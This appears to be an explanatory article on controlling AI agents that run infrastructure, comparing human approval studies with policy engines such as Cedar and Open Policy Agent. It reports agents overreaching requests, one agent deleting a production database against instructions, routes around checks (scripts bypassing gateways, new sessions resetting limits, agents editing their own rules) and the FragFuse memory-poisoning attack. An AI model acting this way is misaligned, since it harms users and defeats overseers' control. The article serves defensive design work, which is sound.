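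The experiment also didn't include a policy engine. Anthropic's reviewer uses more than twenty written rules about what to block, but they are in English, and a model interprets them in light of the user's request. A policy engine might have blocked most of the same commands, since obviously destructive commands are often easy to describe in advance. It would have had more trouble with commands that are dangerous only because the user never asked for them.

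### When users write the rules themselves

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better when they decide in advance. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and purchases. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, going beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

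One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions a model passed to them. A third wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. An "ask" rule prompted them each time it applied.

The rule-writers did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for those who worked with the model. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan estimated the gap between rules and per-action approval at 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between the rule-writers and the model-assisted group was less certain, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People in all three groups reported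 feeling about equally in control.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions came back to them as prompts, and they approved 133 of these. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Rule-writers approved 67% of the overreach prompts they saw, while people who decided every action approved 40%. Selection explains some of this gap, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. But a gap remains if we count every "never" rule as a refusal and every "allow" rule as an approval. By that count, 19 of the 35 rule-writers (54%) let the agent read private messages, compared with 35% of those who decided each action. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but we can't test this with Yan's data.

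People can still approve overreach when software filters an agent's actions and leaves the doubtful ones to them. In the model-assisted group, the model correctly referred all 7 overreach actions to participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because an action can go beyond the request and still be welcome. For example, most people in every group were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight.

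The firm rules also blocked actions that users needed. In the three categories other than private information, participants wrote six "never" rules, which together blocked 11 overreach actions and 11 that the day's tasks required. A rule as broad as "never spend money" blocks the taxi the user asked for along with the lounge pass. All the actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked only unwanted actions, but just 10 of 35 participants chose one.

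An operations team can write narrower rules than these. It might allow an agent to delete servers only in a test environment, or to add capacity only below a set monthly cost. It can also test a draft rule against last month's changes to see what it would have blocked, whereas Yan's participants had to guess what would come up that day. They also wrote their rules alone, in a session of about 11 minutes, for a simulation with no real stakes. The study therefore doesn't show that rules written by professionals would fail, though it does show that a rule which sends the decision back to a person gives no more protection than that person does. A team with hundreds of rules could still depend on approvers if most of its risky actions end in an approval prompt.

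### Whether better information helps

The approvers in these studies may have done badly because the prompts gave them too little information. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions in total. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent instead builds a report from the raw invoices, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. An approver who doesn't know where the report came from would see nothing wrong with that request.

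Each volunteer used one of four screens. The first briefly described the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and summarized their combined consequence in a sentence or two. It did not indicate whether that consequence broke the restriction.

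| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Restriction and stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information appears to have helped volunteers a lot, and most of the improvement came before anyone reorganised it. The consequence screen improved on the log by an adjusted 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from an improvement of 19.7 points to a worsening of 3.8. The consequence screen also didn't help volunteers catch violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps. They approved 7 of 30 with each screen.

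At the median speeds in the table, reviewing 1,000 actions would take about four and a half hours with the short description and more than nine with the consequence screen. Better screens may also make people more suspicious in general, since approvals of harmless requests fell too.

That suspicion would matter more at work, where malicious requests are much rarer than in the study, in which they made up half of the total. If only one of 1,000 requests were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, they would refuse about 83 harmless requests with the short description and have a 45% chance of stopping the harmful one. With the consequence screen, they would refuse about 142 harmless requests and have a 76% chance of stopping the harmful one. Approvers who found that nearly all their refusals were mistaken would probably start refusing less. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation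 to become the main risk when violations are rare.

The frequency of harmful requests may also help explain why catch rates differ so much between studies. People refused 45% of harmful requests with Hossain and colleagues' simplest screen, where half of all requests were harmful. They refused 60% in Yan's study, where 7 in 18 requests were overreach, and 14% in Anthropic's, where each session contained one dangerous prompt. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that rarity is the cause. But a team running infrastructure would hope that dangerous requests are rare, as they were in Anthropic's study.

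Hossain and colleagues also gave the evidence behind their fourth screen to a program that could block actions without asking anyone. The program recorded where each file came from and checked this against the user's restriction, without calling a language model. In 120 malicious runs of one agent, unauthorised outcomes fell from 52 to 6. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. This program is the closest thing to policy-as-code in these studies, and its results suggest that good evidence may help a program more than it helps a tired reader. But the program needs a complete record of what the agent did. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every uncertain case cut the completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

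### Fewer, larger decisions

People might also exercise better judgment if they were asked for approval less often. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests, which fits this idea but doesn't prove it.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can run commands freely, see which files each one changed, and undo its mistakes. When the agent finishes, the user reviews all the actual changes together instead of guessing beforehand what each command will do. YoloFS still requires the user's approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, because reading a password can't be undone.

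In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but they stayed in a temporary area where the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS and interrupted the user less. The design gives people a chance to catch the remaining errors, but these results don't show how often they would do so. A tired reviewer with dozens of changed files may skim them as readily as an approval prompt.

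Changes to infrastructure are also harder to hold for approval than changes to files. A system can keep a deleted document until someone confirms the deletion, but it can't restart a server provisionally. The nearest equivalent is a Terraform plan, which agents don't produce when they call cloud services directly.

Waiting until the end to review an agent's work also has drawbacks. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps, because one early error can spoil everything built on it. Their own interviews suggest that broad advance approval can also allow an agent to do more than people intend. Some practitioners gave an agent access to a whole workspace and then found that it had changed other projects or created unwanted files, all within the access they had granted.

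### Whether to repair the gate or remove it

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, doubts that anyone can fix the problems with repeated human approval. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he points to the normalization of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way to work. He gives the example of a nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day in an emergency room, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency. He expects that people who approve agents' actions will likewise do well at first, then adequately, and that "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

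The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this prediction, but it happened within single sessions and may be ordinary tiredness. Shorter shifts would help with tiredness, but they wouldn't change the mind of an approver who has learned over several months that prompts never matter. The third of practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful over time are closer to what Brandwine describes. An organisation might counter this by planting fake dangerous requests and telling approvers which ones they missed. Anthropic planted such requests to measure attention, but none of these studies tested whether feedback improves it.

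Amazon's alternative is to limit what agents can do. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and software generates narrower permissions for each task. The Next Web notes that none of these measures is foolproof. Amazon also still uses human review. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents.

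Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, accept that current approval prompts work badly but conclude that approval should be redesigned rather than replaced. They cite web browsers' warnings about insecure sites. Most people ignored the early versions, and some experts wanted to abolish them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and many more people heeded them.

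Browser warnings are a good precedent, but they partly support Brandwine, because only one of the three changes, the simpler wording, helped people make a decision. The other two, showing fewer warnings and choosing the safe option automatically, took decisions away from them.

Wang and colleagues' deeper argument is that an instruction such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user wants, and that a better model can't recover information nobody gave it. They also argue that an attacker who can mislead an agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it. As further evidence, they found that 15 of 21 agent products used approval prompts in April 2026, and none relied on a model to infer what the user wanted. That last point is weaker now that Anthropic has made model-based review its default, although control still returns to the user after the reviewer blocks three actions in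 a row or 20 in a session.

The point about missing information is hard to rebut. In the billing example, no policy engine or model can work out that the finance department would prefer slow reports to a bigger bill unless somebody tells it. But somebody could tell it in advance, by setting a spending limit or discussing the plan before work starts. Wang and colleagues show that a person has to supply the intent, but not that the person has to do so by answering a prompt at the moment of action, which is when people performed worst in the experiments.

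Brandwine's argument also applies to whatever replaces the prompts. The programmer Simon Willison shared a passage on his blog about organisations that relax their checks on AI systems because "it worked last time", and so mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Suppose an agent attempts one dangerous action a month and its reviewer misses 11% of these actions, as Anthropic's did in the experiment. Failures would then be about nine months apart on average, and a team that saw nothing go wrong for that long could easily stop reading the reviewer's logs.

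## How a policy engine decides whether an agent may act

A policy engine decides each request by applying written rules, so it avoids both the fatigue of human approvers and the inconsistency of model-based review. The second premise of the case for replacing human approval is that these rules can express an approver's checks. That depends on what the rules can refer to. The rules also help only if the agent's actions must pass through the engine.

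### From a proposed call to a decision

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Other software reads the text and makes the call it describes, so an organisation can check each call before the software makes it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends checking at this point and treating the model as untrusted, because a model can't reliably tell instructions from data.

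Suppose that the agent decides to restart the billing-report service, which is proposal (a). The decision takes four steps:

1. The model outputs a call to a restart tool and names the service.
2. The enforcement point holds the call and turns it into a structured request. The request states the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource it would affect, and the context, which covers anything else the rules need, such as the time or the call's arguments.
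3. The policy engine evaluates its rules on the request and on stored data, for example a record that the service belongs to the billing group.
4. The enforcement point acts on the answer. It makes the call, returns a refusal to the agent, or holds the call until a person decides.

A policy engine's decision is only as reliable as the facts in the request. AWS gives the example of a rule that allows a bulk discount for Platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the model's own call, but this is fairly safe because the tool uses the same number that the engine checked, so a model that wrongly writes 50 orders 50 items. Letting the agent attach "this is a test database" to a deletion would be much less safe, because the engine could approve the deletion even if the claim were false. The enforcement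 point has to look up such facts itself.

### How Cedar reaches an answer

AgentCore Policy, AWS's policy engine for agents' tool calls, has been generally available since March (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the language formally. A Cedar policy has an effect ("permit" or "forbid"), a scope that can limit the principal, action and resource it covers, and optional conditions. The policy matches a request that falls within its scope and meets any conditions.

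Let *P* be the set of "permit" policies that match a request, and *F* the set of "forbid" policies that match it. Cedar's answer is

Allow if *P* ≠ ∅ and *F* = ∅; otherwise Deny.

Cedar denies any request that no policy matches, and a single matching "forbid" policy overrides all matching "permit" policies. Policy order doesn't matter, and evaluation always finishes because the language has no general loops. Cutler and colleagues proved that Cedar denies by default and that "forbid" takes priority, using Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. Customers run a separate program, which the team tests against the Lean version on random inputs. The proofs alone would not have been enough, since this testing has found nearly two dozen bugs.

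A policy can also fail with an error, for instance by reading an attribute that a resource lacks. Cedar's security guide explains that the engine then ignores the policy. Ignoring a "permit" is safe because it only removes a reason to allow the request, but ignoring a "forbid" may let through a request that should be blocked. Cedar's validator catches most such errors in advance by checking policies against a schema, which lists the attributes that each kind of resource must have. This works only if the data supplied with real requests also matches the schema.

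### The three billing proposals

The following Cedar policies would govern the agent in the billing example. For them to work, the enforcement point must calculate the added monthly cost, and every resource the agent could delete must have a true-or-false attribute called "holdsData".

```
// P1: the agent may restart billing services
permit (principal == Agent::"ops",
        action == Action::"restart",
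        resource in Group::"billing");

// P2: it may resize servers for up to $200 more a month
permit (principal == Agent::"ops",
        action == Action::"resize",
        resource in Group::"billing")
when { context.addedMonthlyCost <= 200 };

// P3: it may delete billing resources
permit (principal == Agent::"ops",
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource in Group::"billing");

// F1: nobody may delete a resource that holds data
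forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"delete",
        resource)
when { resource.holdsData };
```

Suppose the larger servers cost an extra $350 a month. Proposal (c), deleting and rebuilding the environment, needs a separate request for each thing the agent deletes, and the table shows two of these requests.

| Request | Facts that matter | Matching policies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) restart the report service | in the billing group | P1 | Allow |
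| (b) resize the servers | adds $350 a month | none | Deny |
| (c) delete a web server | holds no data | P3 | Allow |
| (c) delete the billing database | holds data | P3, F1 | Deny |

The last two rows show a problem with evaluating requests one at a time. If an agent starts with the web servers, the engine lets it delete them and then refuses to let it delete the database. The data is safe, but the failing service is now gone. Each decision is correct for its own request, but together they are worse than either refusing or allowing the restart alone. To avoid this, the engine has to evaluate the whole job before any of it runs.

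### A rule that reads the whole plan

A rule can check a whole Terraform job at once by reading its plan. Many teams write such rules in Rego, the language of the open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent (OPA). OPA's *Policy Language* describes Rego queries as assertions on structured data and traces the language to Datalog, a database query language.

A Rego rule has a body of several expressions, all of which must hold. The engine searches the data for every combination of values that satisfies the body, and each combination can add an element to the rule's result. If two rules build the same set, the set contains the results of both. Unlike Cedar, Rego gives no special meaning to words like "deny". A rule named "deny" produces a set, and whoever configures the pipeline decides that a non-empty set stops the change.

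This rule refuses any plan that would delete a database or a storage volume:

```
package billing.plan

import rego.v1

data_types := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_ebs_volume"}

deny contains msg if {
  some rc in input.resource_changes
  rc.type in data_types
  "delete" in rc.change.actions
  msg := sprintf("%s holds data", [rc.address])
}
```

For proposal (c), the plan would include an entry like this one:

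```
{ "address": "aws_db_instance.billing",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": { "actions": ["delete", "create"] } }
```

All three conditions hold, so "deny" contains the message "aws_db_instance.billing holds data", and the pipeline stops before Terraform deletes anything, including the web servers. For proposal (b), the entries for the servers list only "update", so "deny" is empty and the plan passes unless another rule limits its cost. Proposal (a) produces no plan because a restart doesn't change the configuration files.

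The third condition needs care because Terraform can replace a resource instead of updating it in place. Scalr, which sells software for managing Terraform, points out that Terraform lists two actions for a replacement, "delete" and "create". A rule that looked for a list containing only "delete" would allow the replacement, even though it also erases the database. A sample policy in HashiCorp's *Define Open Policy Agent policies for HCP Terraform* would also miss replacements, because it checks a database's size only when its only listed action is "no-op", "create" or "update".

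Missing values can also let through a change that should be denied. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform* warns that a plan may lack some values, such as the results of functions that Terraform has not yet evaluated. In Rego, an expression that refers to a missing value is undefined, so the rule body containing it fails. A "deny" rule that depends on the value then produces no message, and the change passes. Cedar similarly ignores a "forbid" policy that fails with an error. Policy writers can avoid this in either language by writing rules that require evidence to allow an action rather than to refuse it.

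Rules can also measure the size of a change. An older tutorial, Open Policy Agent's *Terraform Testing*, gives each operation a score. Deleting a group of automatically scaled servers scores 100, creating one scores 10 and modifying one scores 1. A plan is approved automatically only if its total is below 30 and it changes no access permissions. Creating two groups and modifying nine others would pass with 29 points, but modifying a tenth would bring the total to 30 and fail. The weights are guesses about harm, and they are the same for a group that serves every customer and one that serves nobody.

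### Sending the decision to a person

Cedar can only allow or deny, but a company might want someone in finance to decide about the larger servers. Plan checks can easily include that option, because a Rego rule can return any label, including one for human review. Spacelift, which sells software for running Terraform, publishes a sample rule that marks every update or deletion for human review. With that rule, a person would decide on both (b) and (c).

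In August, AWS released Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar for tool calls. Its rules can refer to what the agent has already done, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of an agent that may sell shares only if an approval tool has approved the sale of that stock, in that quantity, within the past hour. A similar rule for the billing service could let the agent move to larger servers only after someone had approved the exact size and number.

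The engine checks only that the approval tool returned "approved". The tool must therefore get its result from a person, through a channel the agent can't use.

Dogwood's rules apply within a session, and the caller chooses the session's identifier. A new session starts with an empty history. A rule that requires approval still works, since the agent only loses any approval it had. But a caller can get around a limit of five restarts an hour by starting a new session, which sets the count back to zero. AWS warns customers about this. It also limits each rule to the last 24 hours of history, so an approval given on Friday can't authorise a change on Monday.

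### What analysis can prove about the rules

Testing a policy shows how it handles the requests someone thought to try. Cedar's designers left out features that would make policies hard to analyse, so a program can also answer questions about how they handle every possible request. The program translates the policies into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which either finds a request that makes the formula true and returns it as a counterexample, or proves that no such request exists.

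*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes five such analyses that AWS uses. They determine whether a set of policies denies every request, whether it allows every request, whether one set allows everything another does, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets allow no requests in common.

The last of these can show that the billing agent will never get permission to delete a resource that holds data. Let *A*(*x*) mean that the billing policies allow request *x*, and let *B*(*x*) mean that *x* is a deletion of a resource that holds data. An engineer writes a second set of policies that allows exactly the requests for which *B*(*x*) is true. The solver then looks for an *x* that satisfies

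*A*(*x*) ∧ *B*(*x*).

F1 makes *A*(*x*) false whenever *B*(*x*) is true, so no request can make both true. The proof covers every resource that fits the schema, including those not yet created. If someone later added an exception to F1 for temporary databases, the solver would return a specific deletion that the changed rules allow.

Torlak proved in Lean that these analyses never miss a real counterexample or report a false one, provided the solver works correctly. On eight example applications, a typical question took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and the analyses found possible mistakes in three of them.

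Comparing two versions of a policy may be the most useful analysis in daily work, because people easily misread exceptions. In AWS's example, a rule grants a bulk discount unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The added condition makes the rule look stricter, but an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. AWS's tool reports that the new version is more permissive.

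All these analyses compare rules with other rules, so they can't show whether a rule matches what its author wanted. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its sample policy requires the amount to be below 500. The policy therefore refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the requirement allows. A solver would find no contradiction in the policy, and a comparison would expose the difference only if someone had also written the requirement correctly in Cedar. The proof about F1 has a similar limit. If someone labels the billing database as holding no data, the engine will allow its deletion and the proof will still be valid.

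### Where to put the check

A policy engine evaluates only the requests that an enforcement point sends it. An enforcement point can sit in at least six places in the infrastructure, including the admission step of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. At that step, Kubernetes checks a request to create, change or delete something in the cluster before carrying it out.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What gets past it |
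|---|---|---|
| Code scan | configuration files, before planning | values that Terraform works out later; direct calls |
| Plan check | everything Terraform would create, update or destroy | direct calls; values missing from the plan; later changes to the real system |
| Kubernetes admission | the full settings of anything about to change in the cluster | resources outside the cluster, such as a cloud database |
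| Cloud permission limits | the identity, operation and resource in each cloud API call | harmful use of permissions the agent needs |
| Gateway in front of the agent's tools | the tool, its arguments, the user and sometimes earlier calls | calls that avoid the gateway; what a script does once it runs |
| Operating system | programs, files and network connections on the agent's machine | the contents of encrypted calls; effects on other machines |

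Suppose the billing agent writes and runs a short Python script that sends the cloud provider a request to delete the database. The code scan and plan check have nothing to examine, because the agent changed no configuration files. Kubernetes isn't involved. The gateway receives a request to run a script, and the operating system registers a Python program opening an encrypted connection. Only the cloud provider's permission check receives an explicit request to delete the database.

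Cloud permissions are therefore the best place for absolute prohibitions, but they are less suitable for rules with conditions. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) points out that these permissions determine whether an identity may perform an operation on a resource, without considering what the agent proposed or why. A gateway can apply more detailed rules, but it has to check the call's arguments. AWS's server for agents offers thousands of cloud operations through a single tool, so a rule based only on the tool's name would have to allow or refuse them all.

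*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested how much difference it makes to enforce rules in the operating system. One rule stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The system labels the agent's processes. It passes the labels on whenever one program starts another or reads a file that a labelled program wrote, so a command inside a script inside another script still counts as the agent's.

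Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real coding projects and replayed 190 recorded sessions, of which 114 broke a rule and 76 obeyed it. A third of the violations were direct, a third happened inside a script, and a third were hidden in a file that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, while three systems that checked tool calls detected between 34% and 40%, and almost none of the hidden ones. All the systems did about equally well on direct violations. Because the researchers deliberately made two thirds of the violations indirect, the gap between ActPlane and the other systems would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

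Stopping a command was often not enough to get the agent to comply. When ActPlane explained which rule the agent had broken and how to satisfy it, the agent ended up complying in 86 of the 114 sessions, compared with 27 when the same engine refused without explanation. However, ActPlane wrongly disrupted 18 of the 76 sessions in which the agent was obedient when it gave explanations, and only 1 when it didn't. Most of the 18 involved overly broad rules, and an agent may follow a badly written rule more faithfully once it has an explanation.

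ActPlane slowed agents' work by about 2%, which few teams would notice. But the experiment involved coding projects, where the important effects are on the agent's own machine. An agent that runs infrastructure mostly affects other machines, through connections whose contents ActPlane doesn't inspect.

### Keeping credentials and rules out of the agent's reach

An agent that has its own cloud password or access key can skip the gateway and call the cloud provider directly. A key that keeps working from one task to the next is called a standing credential. Under He and Yu's proposal, agents would have no standing credentials that can change production systems. A separate program, the broker, would hold that access and use it on the agent's behalf.

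In this design, the agent first submits a proposal to an approval service. If the proposal passes, the service signs a certificate that names the operation, its target and its exact parameters. When the agent asks for the change, the broker checks that the certificate is genuine, current and unused, and that the request matches it. An agent with a certificate for a restart can't use it to delete a database. The broker then creates a temporary credential for that one operation, makes the call itself and records the result.

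The broker also checks whether the rules or the real system have changed since approval. In an example from He and Yu, an agent gets permission to open a firewall port for part of a network. If someone decommissions that part before the change runs, the broker refuses the change. HashiCorp asks reviewers to look at a plan again after a merge, and the broker automates that second look for every action.

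The guarantee holds only if the cloud provider accepts production changes solely from the broker and from emergency accounts that agents can't use. An old access key in a forgotten configuration file would be enough to break it. The broker also refuses every request when it can't reach the service that lists revoked certificates, so a network fault could prevent the agent from restarting the service it was meant to fix.

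An agent must also be unable to edit its own rules. An agent that can change cloud permissions could grant itself the right to delete databases, and one that can edit the policy set could remove F1. An agent could do this without a hostile motive if, while repairing the billing service, it treated a refusal as another fault to repair.

ActPlane prevents an agent from loosening its own rules by loading the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules for itself and for any agents it launches, but it can't remove or weaken the ones it inherited. AgentCore Policy keeps its rules outside the agent's code, so the agent can't edit them as it would edit a file. But the rules are part of a cloud service, so the agent's cloud permissions must also exclude the operations that change them. The example policy in OPA's scoring tutorial refuses automatic approval to any plan that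 changes access permissions, so an agent can't use an automatically approved plan to expand its own.

### Why an instruction in a prompt is not a rule

Writing "never delete a database" in an agent's instructions is much easier than setting up any of this. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may well comply but nothing stops it if it doesn't. Baracaldo describes a coding agent that deleted a production database after being clearly told not to make any changes, and blames the reliance on instructions when ordinary access control was available. With F1 at a gateway that the agent couldn't avoid, the deletion would have failed even if the model had made the same bad decision.

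Attackers can also get around instructions. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that splits a forbidden request into pieces and hides them among harmless text in an agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were in their prompts and three systems that use a model to guard an agent. A Cedar policy doesn't read the agent's memory, so text hidden there can't affect whether it allows a deletion. The text might still lead the agent to do something harmful that the policy permits.

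Baracaldo recommends strict enforcement when someone can state a rule precisely, and accepts weaker methods otherwise. A policy engine can enforce "Do not delete a resource marked as holding data," but "Do not make unnecessary changes" is too vague for an engine, so only a person or a model can try to apply it.

Even when rules are enforced, instructions help the agent plan. An agent that knows it can't delete the database may look for another repair instead of taking down the web servers to prepare for the deletion. AgentCore Policy gives similar guidance by showing agents only the tools that the rules don't always refuse. If an agent still attempts a forbidden call, the engine refuses it.

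## What written rules fail to catch

A policy engine checks whether an action is permitted. A human reviewer can also consider whether the action is sensible and whether anybody wants it. If rules can't express those questions, policy-as-code can replace only part of human approval.

### When every request passes

Suppose that the billing agent works under the four Cedar policies described earlier. It may restart billing services (P1), resize servers for up to $200 more a month (P2) and delete billing resources (P3) unless they hold data (F1). Reports slow down on the last afternoon of the month, and the agent makes these changes:

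- It restarts the report service while the finance department is closing the month's accounts.
- It moves the servers to a larger size three times, adding $180 a month each time.
- It deletes a storage volume that is empty when the engine checks it. Before the deletion runs, a colleague starts restoring a backup to that volume.
- It restarts the service that sends invoices, whose start-up script clears the queue of invoices waiting to go out.

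The engine applies the rules correctly and allows all six requests. The reports are now fast, but the company has lost a batch of invoices and a half-finished restore, interrupted its accountants, and taken on $540 a month in extra costs under a policy whose author had $200 in mind.

A human reviewer might have prevented some of these problems. Anyone who knew the accounting calendar would have postponed the first restart, and anyone who saw the three resizes together would have asked about the cost. But few reviewers would have read the start-up script, and nobody approving the deletion could have seen the restore, because it hadn't started yet.

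### Wishes that nobody wrote down

No rule required the report service to stay up while the accounts close. One more "forbid" policy would fix this, but it is hard to notice the gap before the first interruption.

People often leave such expectations unwritten. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, of agent safety and security. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term.

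Hong and colleagues then tried to work out rules from how some benchmarks scored agents, but the scores contradicted each other. In one sales benchmark, the agent is supposed to refuse to say whether a potential customer is qualified "considering recent discussions", but to answer a nearly identical question that begins "after assessing recent discussions". An operations team may also find that its approvers have been applying different standards, though it has more reason to be consistent than a benchmark's designers do.

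Another fix is to write a new policy for each task. A fixed rule must either allow a personal assistant to send money, which exposes its user to theft, or forbid it, which prevents legitimate refunds. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that avoids this choice. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task alone. The model never sees emails or web pages, where an attacker could hide instructions. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first read the list of transactions. It may then pay only a sender on that list, and only an amount that appears there.

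These policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of hostile instructions hidden in an agent's data, even assuming the attacker fully controlled the agent. On a benchmark with longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the engine as without it.

A policy written from a request can't contain what the request leaves out. For example, an engineer who types "get the billing reports working again" hasn't mentioned the accounts. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a broad policy, and that a user who names the wrong file gets a policy that allows deleting that file. They leave these cases to a separate step in which the user confirms risky actions, because the request doesn't show how much risk the user accepts.

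Hong and colleagues object that task-by-task policies bring back the dependence on a model's judgement that rules were meant to remove. Their argument is strongest for agents with a fixed job, whose rules people can list in advance. An infrastructure agent falls between a fixed-job agent and a general assistant, since its tools are known but its tasks vary. A team could combine fixed rules for whatever must never happen with a narrower policy for each task.

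### Steps that are harmless one at a time

P2 allows three increases of $180 each, despite its $200 limit, because it applies to each request separately. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) demonstrates this problem using 500 requests that were each valid but together formed a pattern of abuse. An engine with no record of earlier requests approved all 500. The paper argues that Cedar and Open Policy Agent would do the same.

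That is true only if nobody gives them the history. Cedar remembers nothing between requests, but a policy can use any fact that the enforcement point supplies. If the enforcement point looks up how much the agent has already added this month, P2's condition can become:

```
when {
  context.addedThisMonth + context.addedMonthlyCost <= 200
};
```

The first resize brings the total to $180 and passes. The second would bring it to $360, so the engine rejects it. The running total should come from the cloud provider's records, not the session's history.

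Other sequences of actions are dangerous because of where their inputs came from or because a necessary earlier step was missed. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes recording which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each action, so that a rule can require an action's history to include a particular approval.

How well this works depends on the record. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested five general rules about history on recorded agent runs. One of them requires an approval before anything destructive:

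□ ∀*a* (destructive(*a*) → ♦ approved(*a*)).

Here □ means "at every moment" and ♦ means "at some earlier moment". The five rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). On banking tasks they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

The poor results were largely due to the recordings, which contained no approvals. No destructive action could satisfy the rule, so a rule about history amounted to a list of risky tools. The same rules should work better at a company that logs approvals.

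An attacker may also be able to write to the history. Kekatos and colleagues tried a rule that accepts a payment if the recipient's name appeared earlier in the run. One planted line containing the name defeated it in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Accepting only names returned by the proper lookup blocked this attack without flagging more harmless runs.

### Facts that change after the check

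A policy engine can approve the deletion of a storage volume that is empty when the engine checks it but in use by the time the deletion runs. Human approvals are usually even more out of date, since a proposal might wait twenty minutes in a chat thread before someone approves it. Checking again as the action takes effect addresses this, but a team has to decide what the second check should cover.

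Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared possible checks on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job, deleting a stored file and granting a role. They ran the operations on a PostgreSQL database and changed something just before each write. Some changes made the action unsafe, as when a data snapshot failed validation just before the agent put it into use. Other changes were harmless, such as an update to the same snapshot's audit record.

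| The write goes ahead only if | Unsafe writes after listed hazards | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Unlisted hazards that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| the record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| the written safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 5 of 5 |

With no check, every hazard that the written conditions covered led to an unsafe write. Checking the conditions in a separate step before the write did no better, because the change that made the write unsafe came between the check and the write.

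Testing only the written conditions when a change is made can miss problems that the author of those conditions didn't list. In one of the five unlisted cases, the approval for a new role expired. In another, the remaining server quota ran out. The check avoids needless blocks by ignoring everything outside its conditions, so it let all five through. The cruder version check stopped three of them without needing a list of specific problems. A team might therefore test only the written conditions for restarts and add the version check for deletions, where a needless block does much less harm than a mistake.

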